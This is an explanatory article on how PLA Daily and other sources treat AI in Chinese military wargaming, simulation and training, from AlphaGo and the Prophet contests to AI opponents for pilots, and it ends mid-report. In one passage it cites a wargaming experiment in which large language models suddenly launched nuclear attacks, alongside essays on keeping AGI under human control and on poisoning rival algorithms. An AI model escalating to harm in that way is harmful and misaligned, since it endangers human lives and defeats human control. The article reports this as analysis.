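# PLA Daily on AI in military training, simulation and wargaming

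## The newspaper, and why the PLA trains through simulation

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, Chinese military authors have argued that artificial intelligence should play the enemy in wargames, train soldiers and help commanders plan operations. PLA Daily has carried much of that debate. Foreign analysts rely heavily on the newspaper, partly because the PLA keeps its formal evaluations of units secret.

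### What the paper is and how to read it

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1956. Since February 2018 it has belonged to the PLA News Communication Centre, a merger of the military's main news outlets under the Commission's Political Work Department, which runs Party, ideological and personnel work in the forces. State Media Monitor, a project that classifies news outlets by who controls them, reports in *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026) that the paper's staff are serving personnel or military civilians, promoted through the military's own ranks and titles. The PLA expects units down to the squad to subscribe. No outside board or regulator can overrule the military's political authorities on what the paper prints. The Commission is open about the paper's purpose. In Xinhua's *Xi congratulates PLA Daily on its 70th anniversary* (2025), the Commission's vice chairman Zhang Shengmin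 tells the staff to keep conveying the voice of the Party's Central Committee and the Commission.

The newspaper's articles come in several genres, which provide different kinds of evidence. The Military Forum page prints signed essays about ideas. On 7 May 2020 it ran four, under column names such as "Contending Views". In one, *管控好智能化风险* ("Keeping the Risks of Intelligentization Under Control"), Xu and Yang (2020) warned that an automated battlefield would leave an opponent so little time to decide that both sides would be tempted to strike first. Beside it, Li Jiyong wrote that future infantry must still be ready to fight with the bayonet. So essayists can publish concerns about military technology, and they need not all be enthusiastic about it.

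Reporters' accounts from units name people and events, and are mostly favourable. A typical one, published on 16 February 2019 (PLA Daily, 2019), followed officers who had attended a political conference with Xi Jinping, the Party leader and chairman of the Commission. It reported that the crew of submarine 372 had raised its pass mark in basic subjects to 90 points and then fired two missiles together, both of which hit.

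The newspaper's criticism of the military appears in its commentaries. On the Bayi Commentary page of PLA Daily (2018) for 9 July, a writer compared some commanders to learner drivers who never drive without an instructor, because their units had completed ocean voyages and missile launches only with help from higher headquarters or outside technicians. A cartoon on the same page mocked a headquarters whose patrol had stopped a clerk on the way to get a signature that the headquarters itself had asked for.

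In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), who searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, points out that nothing appears in the paper without authorization. The articles can therefore show which positions the PLA has endorsed and kept repeating, but not what individual officers privately believe. Similarly, an account of a successful exercise is evidence that the PLA wanted readers to hear of one, but weak evidence of how well the equipment worked.

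Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, thinks the PLA's published self-criticism is mostly sincere. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Blasko describes it as the PLA's way of talking to itself, since units study such articles in compulsory political sessions and few are translated into English. But in longer testimony to a US congressional commission, *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (2019), Blasko says that once superiors began to reward units for discovering problems, some did so for show, often reporting the same ones as the year before. PLA Daily warned against this "problem show" in 2015 and again in 2018. In *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, Blasko advises comparing the self-criticism with what the PLA does and refrains from doing.

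### An army that has not fought since 1979

China last fought a war in 1979, a brief one with Vietnam. Thirty years later Zhang Youxia, then commander of the Shenyang Military Region, complained publicly that the PLA had not seen combat for many years while other armies had, and that the gap was growing by the day. Zhang later became a vice chairman of the Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Lim reckons they were the last two people at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience.

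The PLA uses the term "peace disease" (*heping bing*) for what happens to soldiers after a long peace: they stop expecting to fight, take shortcuts and go through the motions in training. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, whose figures Blasko cites, found that this term and two closely related ones appeared about 565 times in PLA Daily between 2012 and mid-2018. The count measures how hard the leadership was pushing the theme, but not how serious the problem was.

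A more specific complaint, known as the "Five Incapables", dates from 2015. The complaint is that "some" officers cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops, or deal with the unexpected. Johnston found the slogan in 163 PLA Daily articles by the end of 2018. All five are command skills that call for a map and a clock rather than weapons or vehicles, so an officer can practise them indoors many times at little cost.

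That is much of the appeal of wargaming. In *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory* (Institute for the Study of War, 2021), Elsa Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin report that Chinese military leaders value it as a way to "learn warfare from the laboratory". Lessons from wargames go into field exercises, which in turn shape the next wargames. The PLA prefers computerized games to other forms, which Kania and McCaslin connect with cost and with the old weakness in command decisions. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), PLA staffs also use wargames in planning, to show a commander the likely results of different courses of action. The commander then adjusts the plan.

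### Wargames, simulations and blue forces

A wargame (*bingqi tuiyan*) is a rule-based contest in which players command simulated forces against an opponent. A simulation is a computer model of equipment, forces or terrain, used to train people or test plans, with or without an opponent. The two overlap, and people confuse the terms. Hsieh's *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術* ("US–China Technology Competition and Dual-Use Technology", 2023), written for Taiwan's defence research institute, distinguishes them by origin and purpose. Computer-assisted wargames grew out of board games and mainly train people to make decisions. Simulation models grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of how to use resources well, and produce statistics for comparing plans.

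In an invented example, red has ten turns to take a road junction that blue defends. Red's player sees three of red's own tank companies on a map of hexagons, but no enemy units. The player sends one company down the road and keeps two in a wood. Blue's player has hidden an anti-tank platoon in a village, with orders to fire at anything within two kilometres. The computer moves the tanks as far as the road allows, finds a clear line of sight from the village, looks up a 60 per cent chance of a hit for each shot and draws random numbers to decide which shots hit. Red loses half a company, but its player now knows where the platoon is and has nine turns left to shell the village, go round it or rush past.

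Even this small case has unequal sides, a result partly decided by chance, and single decisions that carry high risk. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wargames from Go and similar contests by these features.

In simulation for planning, the computer can run the same attack a thousand times with no players and both sides' orders fixed. Red might take the junction in 620 of those runs. In another of the Military Forum essays of May 2020, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang warned against reading too much into such a figure. Some forecasts are wrong because of bad data or models, which people can correct. Others are wrong because war itself is random. Outcomes vary so widely that one run, or the average of many, may be far from what happens, and this can't be corrected. Hu and Wang would therefore use experiments and wargames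 to explore and diagnose a problem, not to predict who will win.

The essay went further and argued that wargames had become less useful as computers took them over. Its examples of famous successes, including the games before Pearl Harbor and those behind the blitzkrieg, all predate the computer. It proposed letting computers handle routine matters like movement and fuel while people decide on command and damage. This skepticism fits poorly with the PLA's ambition, as the U.S. Department of Defense describes it, to develop theories that thoroughly predict what future war will be like. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because predicting the character of a war differs from predicting the result of a battle. Still, the essay shows that the newspaper would print serious doubts about a method the PLA officially favours.

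In Chinese exercises the enemy is blue and the PLA's own side is red, the reverse of Western usage. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army paper, attributes the colours to the PLA's descent from the Red Army. A blue force is whatever plays the enemy, and it can be a live unit. The PLA has used some form of opposing force since 1975 and formed new dedicated ones in 2014. The best known, at the Zhurihe base in Inner Mongolia, copies the structure of a US combined arms brigade. In a wargame, the blue force may be a few officers at a terminal. In an AI blue force, software makes some or all of the decisions. The Chinese term for a contest between people and such a program is human-machine confrontation (*renji duikang*).

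The last term, intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), is the vaguest. It is the PLA's name for a form of war shaped by AI, which it expects to follow today's "informatized" war, the war of networks and precision weapons. An essayist in PLA Daily (2019), on the Military Forum page of 20 June, argued that one form of war replaces another only when equipment, the organization of forces and the way they fight all change in kind, with equipment as the decisive factor. The essayist's sequence ran from cold weapons through firearms and mechanized war to informatized war. In the essayist's view, war in 2019 was still moving toward the advanced stage of the informatized form, with intelligentized features growing clearer. Chinese writers have nonetheless described intelligentized warfare in some detail. CNA (2021), a US research organization, found that they expected AI to carry war into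 outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions, and armies to attack an enemy's perceptions by corrupting its data and algorithms.

### Computer wargaming before machine learning

Mao Zedong distrusted professional officers, and many military schools closed during the Cultural Revolution. Dean Cheng, then at the Heritage Foundation, writes in War on the Rocks' *The People’s Liberation Army on Wargaming* (2015) that it is unclear how much wargaming went on in those years. In 1979, China set up a research structure for operational analysis and began to apply lessons from industry to military problems. Elsa Kania notes in China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) that by the late 1980s and the 1990s there were also attempts to use expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by specialists.

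The Gulf War of 1990–91 convinced the PLA that it had prepared for the wrong kind of war, and more software followed, such as "Joint 99" and "Red Star". Cheng quotes a Chinese assessment that "leaders don't trust it" and that units did not want to use it either. One problem was that nobody had settled whether programmers or officers should be in charge. Work was also duplicated, since the army's staff college at Shijiazhuang, the military region headquarters and possibly the services each had their own wargaming centre, and their games had little in common. Earlier wargames had also tended to follow a script or let somebody's opinion decide the result.

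In 1997 Hu Xiaofeng moved from the National University of Defense Technology to the National Defense University in Beijing to take charge of the effort, reportedly on the Commission's order. Hu had studied systems engineering in the department of Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile and space programmes. In 1999 the PLA consolidated its scattered laboratories and wargaming projects, with the National Defense University at the centre and Hu as chief designer. The team interviewed hundreds of officers across several military regions and wrote more than ten million lines of code.

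The first product, in the early 2000s, was "Whetstone", a series of models for training commanders at the operational (campaign) level. It ran over a military intranet and was China's first computer-based campaign exercise on the scale of a war zone. "Absolute Victory" followed, for strategic decisions, and included economics and politics. From 2007 Hu apparently worked on combining the operational and strategic levels in one system. By 2013 the Chinese press was reporting smaller tactical games in the military regions and the services.

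The new games gave players more freedom and hid information from them as a real enemy would. They also made the umpire's rulings harder to dispute. When one game showed heavy casualties, the players could look at the calculations behind the figure. An unnamed chief of staff of a group army told a Chinese reporter that the fog of war in these games had thoroughly changed how commanders think, though officers often say such things to reporters. Cheng's history relies on Chinese press reports and PLA writings and often qualifies its claims with "apparently", so its general outline is more reliable than its details.

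Hu and Luo (2016), in *Wargaming*, presented the wargame as decision support for managing complex systems, whose parts affect one another too much for anyone to work out the whole from the pieces. In the games Cheng describes, the players made the decisions and the computer calculated the results.

### The policy steps of 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan covers China's whole AI effort, but one sentence on military uses calls for the new AI technologies to give strong support to command decisions, defence equipment and *junshi tuiyan*, literally "military deductions". Kania explains that phrase as wargaming and operations research; "military simulation" is a looser translation.

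Xi Jinping's statement carried more weight inside the PLA. In his report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, Xi called on the military to speed up "military intelligentization", which Kania reads as raising the term to a guiding concept for modernization. The PLA's published goals for 2027 still include the faster, integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The speech was also an instruction to PLA Daily, whose annual report lists publicizing the decisions of the Party's Central Committee among its duties. The paper would therefore have published more articles about AI after October 2017 whether or not units had anything new to train with.

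## The argument from Go to war

In March 2016, nineteen months before Xi's speech, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won eighteen world titles at Go. Google's London subsidiary DeepMind had built the program. The PLA usually looks to other countries' wars for lessons, but this time a game influenced its thinking, as Kania (2017) points out in *AlphaGo and Beyond*.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

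In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The game is difficult because there are so many possible moves. Science and Technology Daily (2016) told Chinese readers during the match that Go has an average of 250 possible moves a turn, against 35 in chess. At that rate, there are more than 15 million ways to play the next three moves. AlphaGo therefore needed a way to ignore most moves and to judge a position without playing it out to the end.

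It did both with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. A "policy network" gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on the games of human experts to predict what a strong player would do. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. A second network, the "value network", learned from positions in these games to estimate which side would win.

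AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks in a tree search. For each candidate move, it kept three numbers: P, the policy network's probability; N, the number of times the search had tried the move; and Q, the average result of those tries. It next explored the move with the highest total of Q plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Suppose the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N). An orthodox move with P = 0.40, N = 9 and Q = 0.50 scores 0.54. An odd-looking move with P = 0.10, N = 1 and Q = 0.52 scores 0.57, so the search tries the odd-looking move next. At the end of each line it explored, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. After exploring many thousands of lines, it played the move it had tried most often.

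So a program that began by imitating people could end up playing differently from them. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's search selected its 37th move even though its own policy network gave about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. All of this depends on Go's rules, which determine exactly what position follows from each move and who has won.

### From the board to the command post

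The military argument was roughly that Go resembles command, because a player has to weigh the whole board, give up ground in one place to gain it in another, and decide without being able to calculate everything. A machine had beaten the best players with moves that experts had not considered. Proponents concluded that a machine might also find stratagems that commanders miss, and that the PLA should therefore bring AI into its wargames, training and eventually planning.

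The claim about new moves is the best supported. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes players of all levels trying out the program's ideas and re-examining centuries of inherited knowledge. Fan Hui, the second author, was the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015. People outside the military also saw uses for AlphaGo beyond Go. *Where does AlphaGo go?* (2016), a summary of a paper in a Chinese automation journal, presents the program's architecture as suitable for complex problems unrelated to games.

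The argument that AI could devise new stratagems as well as new Go moves comes from a workshop. Kania's second article of June 2017, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, cites a summary of the workshop published in the journal *China Military Science* in April 2016. The summary's title linked the Lee match to command decisions. The Economist later described what was apparently the same event, at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. According to American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019), which quotes the Economist article, the workshop concluded that an AI could create "tactics and stratagems superior to those of a human ...". That wording is a translation relayed through several sources. Writing in the Party journal *Qiushi* in August 2016, the Commission's Joint Staff Department called for the use of AI in a new joint command system.

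Very little of the argument from Go can be traced to PLA Daily. Kania credits two of the most relevant articles to China Military Online, a PLA news site. Chen Hanghui's article appeared on 18 March 2016, three days after the match ended, and Kania cites it for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. The other, Yuan Yi's "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?", dates from 12 January 2017. Kania cites it for the view that AlphaGo marked a turning point because the program had shown a capacity for analysis comparable to what war requires. Zhu Qichao, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, also brought up AlphaGo, but in the English-language China Daily. In that article, *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017), Zhu expected AI to make wars quicker and more precise.

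Kania cites two PLA Daily articles from the same period. Pang Hongliang's "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn", published on 28 January 2016, is Kania's source for the PLA's close study of the Third Offset, an American programme to keep a military lead through new technology. The other, published on 7 March 2017, reports the views of Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Commission's Science and Technology Commission. Liu predicted that AI would change how units organize, equip themselves and fight, and warned: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In Kania's account, neither article's argument depends on Go, and Pang's article appeared six weeks before Lee played AlphaGo. AlphaGo seems to have become a famous example in an argument that was already under way.

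Kania also writes that the match appears to have captured the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels", citing a series of seminars and symposiums. These events show that military institutes took the result seriously, but they are weaker evidence of what members of the Commission thought.

### Where a wargame differs from Go

Hu Xiaofeng, the wargame designer, examined the comparison with He Xiaoyuan and Tao Jiuyang in a 2017 article on AlphaGo's breakthrough and the challenges of wargaming, published in the civilian journal *Science and Technology Review*. As Yin and colleagues summarize it, Hu's team saw new opportunities in AlphaGo's techniques but thought the hard part of wargaming was simulating intelligent human behaviour. They reduced the problem to two tasks, understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next, and called the first a bottleneck. They also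 argued that what a commander must understand depends on the level of command. For instance, a platoon leader may only need to know where a tank is, while a theatre commander needs to know whether the attack it belongs to is a feint. In Go, the situation is the board, which both players can see.

Yin and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then compared wargames with games that AI had already mastered, including two-player no-limit poker and StarCraft, a video game in which players build and direct armies in real time.

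| Source of difficulty | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long chains of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strategies that beat one another in a circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Units that must cooperate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance combined with high risk | No | No | No | Yes |

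Hidden information changes what counts as a good move. A Go player can look for the best move in the current position, but a wargame player doesn't know the position and has to choose a move that works reasonably well across many possible ones, while the enemy does the same.

Yin and colleagues use the last row for chance in how a game decides the result of an attack, so it leaves out the kind of chance found in poker. In the wargames they describe, the computer grades an attack, adjusts the grade, looks up a result and corrects it, with simulated dice affecting the last two steps. The same shot may destroy a squad or do nothing. StarCraft has a little of this chance, but its players can build new units, whereas a company lost in a wargame cannot be replaced. Chance also makes learning much harder for a program, because a sound decision may end in disaster and a foolish one may succeed, so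 the program needs many more games to tell them apart.

Unequal sides are a particular problem for self-play. AlphaGo could improve by playing itself because both players had practically the same task. In some of the scenarios, however, red is weaker than blue but has better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. If red loses nearly every game, its program gets little useful information about how to improve, and blue's program gets little practice against good opponents.

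The number of possible orders is also much larger than in Go, where a player never has more than 361 placements to choose from. On a map of hexagons, a unit can move in six directions or stay where it is, so a player with ten units has 7<sup>10</sup>, or 282,475,249, joint orders to choose from in one turn, not counting decisions to fire. Where both sides give orders at once, each of red's combinations can meet any of blue's, which makes about 80 quadrillion pairs. Red also cannot look for the best reply to blue's orders, because it does not know them yet. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always does the same thing becomes easy to beat.

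These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty. If the ten units were independent, a program could choose for each separately and compare only 70 options. Real units are partly dependent on one another, since a tank company's move may be wise only if the artillery fires first. Yin and colleagues add that actions take different lengths of time, so units that need to cooperate finish their moves at different moments. Most AI test games leave out this complication.

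The rules of Go settle who has captured a stone, but a wargame's hit probabilities and movement rates are estimates about the world. If the designers give an anti-tank platoon a 60 per cent chance of a hit when the true figure is 40, a program that plays a million games may find a defence that works only at 60. The better the program is at finding unexpected ways to win, the more likely it is to find ones that exploit mistakes in the model. Bad weather, damaged bridges, morale and unplanned reinforcements add to the problem, and Yin and colleagues found little research on how programs cope with such surprises. The rules also change from game to game. In a state television report carried by Huanqiu, the reporter says that a wargame is not simply "playing chess" and explains that PLA designers refine the rules of engagement for each battle, on a principle of "one war, one game".

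### How far poker and StarCraft answer the objections

Defenders of the analogy can reply that AI has also beaten top players at games with hidden information. Libratus beat leading professionals at poker, although it couldn't see their cards. It developed its strategy over many simulated hands by reducing regret, a measure of how much better other choices would have done, and calculated a more detailed strategy for the later stages of a hand as it reached them. DeepMind's AlphaStar then beat top players at StarCraft, which also involves thousands of decisions per game and units that have to work together. To avoid learning a style that beat only itself, AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents, some of which were there only to find its weaknesses. *From Chess to Warfighting* (Hsieh, 2021), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, treats such games as the step between Go and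 computer wargames, and argues that AI has to prove itself in wargames before it can contribute to military decisions.

That refutes the claim that machines cannot handle hidden information or long games. Yin and colleagues accept this, and think the technical basis for strong wargame programs already exists. But when their survey went to press in 2021 (the journal printed it in 2023), they knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides or of chance combined with high risk. Two of the learning experiments they cite used very small, balanced battles, one with two tanks a side. Most of the programs entered in Chinese wargame competitions followed rules that their developers had based on the methods of good human players, rather than learning to play.

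The institute's own AlphaWar learned first from human games and then through self-play. In 2020 experienced players could not tell it from a human opponent. That test measured how closely it resembled a human player, but the military argument depends on a machine that outplays or surprises people. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that AlphaWar trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons. AI has advanced enormously since then, so these results are a poor guide to what a program could do today. They do show how much of the military argument was still a forecast when military authors were making it.

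The remaining difficulty is data. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a review of the field, attributes the successes at Go and StarCraft to plentiful data from human games or from simulation. Records of expert wargames are scarce, and the PLA has hardly any recent wars to draw on. Self-play can replace the records, but it takes a lot of computing power. According to Yin and colleagues, training AlphaStar took more than 50,000 conventional processors in addition to specialized chips. Self-play also can't show how an actual enemy behaves, because games between two copies of a program show only how that program fights, which may have little to do with how the US Navy fights.

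### Li Minghai's "algorithm game"

By 2019 some Chinese authors had moved from describing the machine as a gifted player to describing war as a contest between machines. Senior Colonel Li Minghai, who taught at the PLA's National Defense University, called this the "algorithm game" (*suanfa boyi*). *Boyi* is the word for "game" in the Chinese term for "game theory". Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, trace the phrase to two articles that Li published early that year. Their account is good evidence that the idea was Li's, but it does not establish that the phrase was a PLA Daily slogan.

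Eastwood (2019), in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, groups the concept with other PLA concepts for using new technology to see the battlefield more clearly than the enemy does. Wang and Dotson see its purpose as "war control", the ability to direct the course of a conflict and manage its escalation. The link to escalation is their inference about where the concept might lead, though Li's concerns seem consistent with it. In a Global Times op-ed on cyberspace warfare, Li urged the PLA to use AI to overtake the United States, and put command and decision-making first among the areas for breakthroughs.

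If both sides have capable programs, having one is no longer an advantage in itself, and each side has a reason to attack the data the other's program relies on. Unlike a Go player, who can't secretly move the stones, an enemy in war can jam sensors, plant false signals or corrupt training data. Xu and Yang warned in their May 2020 PLA Daily essay that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when someone poisons the data, and that breaking into an enemy's systems is normal in war. Zhang's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, puts the algorithm game at the centre of the PLA's wargaming reforms and recommends countering it with polluted data and tactical deception.

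### Hu Xiaofeng returns to the subject

Hu kept working on the technical problem and in 2021 published *Intelligent Wargaming System* (Hu and Qi, 2021), on what the next generation of wargames needed to change. That same year, Yin and colleagues were already asking whether large pre-trained models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, could learn to play wargames. One obstacle they saw was that wargames from company to brigade level, unlike language models, have no obvious training task in common.

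On 21 January 2025 PLA Daily's Military Forum page published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the National Defense University. The editor's note describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Rong and Hu write that many people regard today's large models as aids that improve existing weapons without transforming war. They expect AGI to be different, chiefly because it would speed up science and technology.

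Most of the essay is about what could go wrong. AGI might reduce miscalculation, one cause of war, but its opacity would create new uncertainty, and any advantage it gave the attacker would tempt each side to strike first. It would be a weaker deterrent if it were not allowed to fire, but letting it fire would put human lives under the control of something with no stake in them. Rong and Hu cite a wargaming experiment, which they credit to Cornell University, in which large language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They repeat the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They also doubt that AGI could grasp war in practice, as opposed to in theory, and they insist that AI stay under human control.

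In the 2017 article, Hu's team saw machines' limited understanding as the problem. They wanted better wargames and programs that could understand a battle and decide well, and they took AlphaGo as a sign that such programs might be possible. In 2025, Hu and Rong asked what happens if machines understand too much for people to supervise them. They used wargames as evidence of danger, and speculated that simulated fighting might one day settle a war before it began.

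Some of the difference is surely due to genre. One text is a technical article for researchers, and the other is a newspaper essay full of open questions, written with a different co-author, so it would be rash to conclude that Hu had turned against AI in wargames. The essay lists training and decision-making among AI's current military uses without objecting to either, and ends by urging readers to embrace AGI boldly while staying cautious. Both texts treat human judgment as the hardest thing to reproduce, but Hu's team had set out to simulate it, while Rong and Hu doubt that any machine could copy it completely.

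## Contests and training reports

About eighteen months after the Lee match, programs in China began playing wargames against people. Accounts of those games, and of the AI that units later trained with, often treat four claims as one: the AI wins, the people who train against it improve, training costs less, and the skill carries over to combat. Each claim needs its own evidence. A program could beat every pilot in a brigade and teach them nothing. Even pilots who get very good at beating it may be no better prepared for combat if it flies unlike any US Air Force pilot.

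### The scored contests

In September 2017 the China Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, co-sponsored a forum on AI and wargaming at the National Defense University. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which later built AlphaWar, presented a program called Prophet 1.0 (*Xianzhi*) there. It beat human teams 7–1 without help during play. In December it beat top teams 3–1. Kania, writing in China Brief, cites Global Times for the first score and Science Network, a science news site, for the second, not PLA Daily. The game was probably "Iron Armored Assault Group", a tactical game of attack and defence on several kinds of terrain. In slides from 2019, Kania lists it as the game for the 2017 national wargame tournament and says Prophet was first tried at a tournament that year.

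The third score comes from "Decisive Victory", a contest held in April 2018 by the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state rocket maker. A program named Xiao Yi beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University 6–2. Kania's source for this score is the rocket maker itself. Nothing in Kania's account suggests that the losing players were commanders.

These are very few games. If the two sides were equally good and no game affected another, the program would win at least seven games of eight with probability 9/256, or 3.5 per cent, at least six of eight with probability 37/256, or 14.5 per cent, and at least three of four with probability 5/16, or 31 per cent. Only Prophet's first score, 7–1, is hard to attribute to luck. Its two matches together make ten wins in twelve, and equal sides would produce at least ten about 1.9 per cent of the time.

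Prophet was therefore probably better than the teams it met, but it's hard to tell by how much. A program that won only 60 per cent of its games in the long run would finish 7–1 or better about one time in nine. The assumptions are also doubtful. If a scenario gave the attacker a 70 per cent chance of winning, whoever was playing, and the program always attacked, it would finish 7–1 or better a quarter of the time even if it was no better than its opponents. Kania doesn't say which side Prophet played.

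The games reported in the press may be a selective sample, since organizers who want to promote their work have a reason to publicize the wins. Kania's slides mention thousands of rounds between people and programs, or between programs. Universities, institutes and companies also entered their programs in another contest, "Prophet · Battle Sage", from September to December 2018, but Kania gives no scores for it.

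The PLA itself hosted a more ambitious contest in 2020, through the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department. The National University of Defense Technology and two state defence companies helped to run it. Marcus Clay's *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020) describes the contest, drawing on its official website. Entrants trained an AI on the organizers' simulator to plan reconnaissance, jamming and coordinated strikes. The Red side aimed to paralyse the enemy's command by hitting two command posts on enemy-held islands. Each side could direct nearly a hundred units of fifteen types, including bombers, early-warning aircraft, destroyers and air-defence missiles. Clay, who works at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reads the official scenario, a sovereignty dispute over occupied islands, as a euphemism for an invasion of Taiwan.

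This was a much harder problem than a tank battle because red and blue had different tasks and dozens of units had to work together. Yin and colleagues thought these two features would be among the hardest for programs to handle. Clay gives no results, so the contest shows what the PLA wanted AI to do but not whether AI could do it. Clay thinks the PLA's contests matter because they bring new people and ideas into a procurement system that had been hard for outsiders to enter.

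### Wargames in the units

In December 2025, eight years after Prophet's debut, twenty units and academies demonstrated their wargames to one another at Xuchang, in Henan province. According to a state television report carried by Huanqiu, 2025 was the first year the PLA and the People's Armed Police had run such trials at scale.

Some of the AI at Xuchang was used to umpire games rather than to play the enemy. The Naval Aviation University had made a manual tactical game for sea and air combat. Players learned it quickly, but working out the result of each engagement took a lot of calculation and time, so the university added software to do it. The television reporter also lists larger systems with built-in AI opponents, such as "Miaosuan" and "Mozi", but gives no scores for games against officers.

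### What a human blue force provides

Units had opponents to train against before AI arrived, and an AI blue force has to be compared with those. On 9 July 2018, PLA Daily reported on a naval joint training base that had no permanent blue force. Its deputy commander, Lei Xiangyuan, had led the blue side several times with seven or eight staff officers and about twenty soldiers. He borrowed the rest of the force, and any ship, aircraft or shore unit in the navy could be assigned to play the enemy. A destroyer flotilla with the PLA's most advanced warships did so regularly.

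The base also used outside experts. Professors from the naval colleges helped devise blue's tactics, and one of them worked foreign forces' latest methods into that year's exercises. The reporters found only civilians from the defence industry in a camouflaged cabin beside the control centre. They helped blue imitate enemy equipment that sailors could not imitate convincingly by themselves.

The base's commander, Shen Yibing, described on the same page how units play the enemy badly. Some put their effort into enemy flags, uniforms and turns of phrase. Others know little about how the enemy fights and only want to beat red with a trick. Shen wanted blue to think like the enemy, to confront red with whatever it feared or lacked, and to stop caring who won.

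All this takes up ships and experts' time, and the results depend on how well people temporarily assigned to the blue force know their role. Asia Times, summarizing a US Naval War College report, describes the navy's blue force less favorably than PLA Daily does, as makeshift and unprepared at first but more realistic as the navy added virtual technology. Software is attractive because it is always available. By Shen's standard, though, winning does not necessarily make a blue force good.

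### Fang Guoyu against the simulator

On 12 June 2021, PLA Daily reported that an AI opponent had beaten a prize-winning fighter pilot in a simulator. Two foreign accounts give the details, Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights* and Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, written for the defence publisher Janes. The pilot, Fang Guoyu, belonged to a brigade under the Central Theatre Command. Pilots from an undisclosed brigade in that command had developed the system with unnamed research institutes.

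Fang won easily at first. After he won one fight with skilful flying, the AI used the same tactics to shoot him down. Fang said that a move which beat it today would be "in its hands tomorrow". According to Tate, Fang eventually could not beat the AI at all.

So the AI learned from the pilots it fought, although neither account explains how. Engineers may have retrained it on recordings between sessions, or it may have adjusted by itself. It is even less clear what the pilots gained. The brigade commander, Du Jianfeng, praised the AI's flying and its "flawless" tactical decisions and said that it forced pilots to be more creative, but he was assessing his own brigade's project.

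PLA Daily left out almost every useful figure, including how many fights there were, how many each side won, how long the AI took to catch up, and how Fang did against human opponents before and after. Tate points out that it didn't describe the scenarios either, and infers from the context that these were mainly close-range fights. There is a score for a US contest in the summer of 2020, in which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA put an AI against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and the AI won 5–0. By the coin-toss measure, the chance of a 5–0 win is 3.1 per cent, which makes the result about as strong as Prophet's 7–1.

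Even a full list of Fang's results would not show whether Fang had improved, because the AI opponent was improving too. A pilot who was learning quickly could still lose more often each week. The brigade could have kept an early version of the AI and had Fang fight it again a month later. Or it could have trained one group of pilots against the AI and another only against people, then matched both against opponents that neither group had faced.

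### The Rocket Force's virtual battlefield

PLA Daily gave a much closer account of an AI blue force in October 2026, from a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("With AI Put to Good Use, the 'Virtual Battlefield' Comes Ever Closer to Real Combat"; Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) opens in the brigade's digital training centre as an unidentified aircraft approaches the missile position at an altitude of 1,000 metres. The commander judges it a serious threat and puts the unit on its highest alert. At the distant position, real crews move their equipment to its assigned places.

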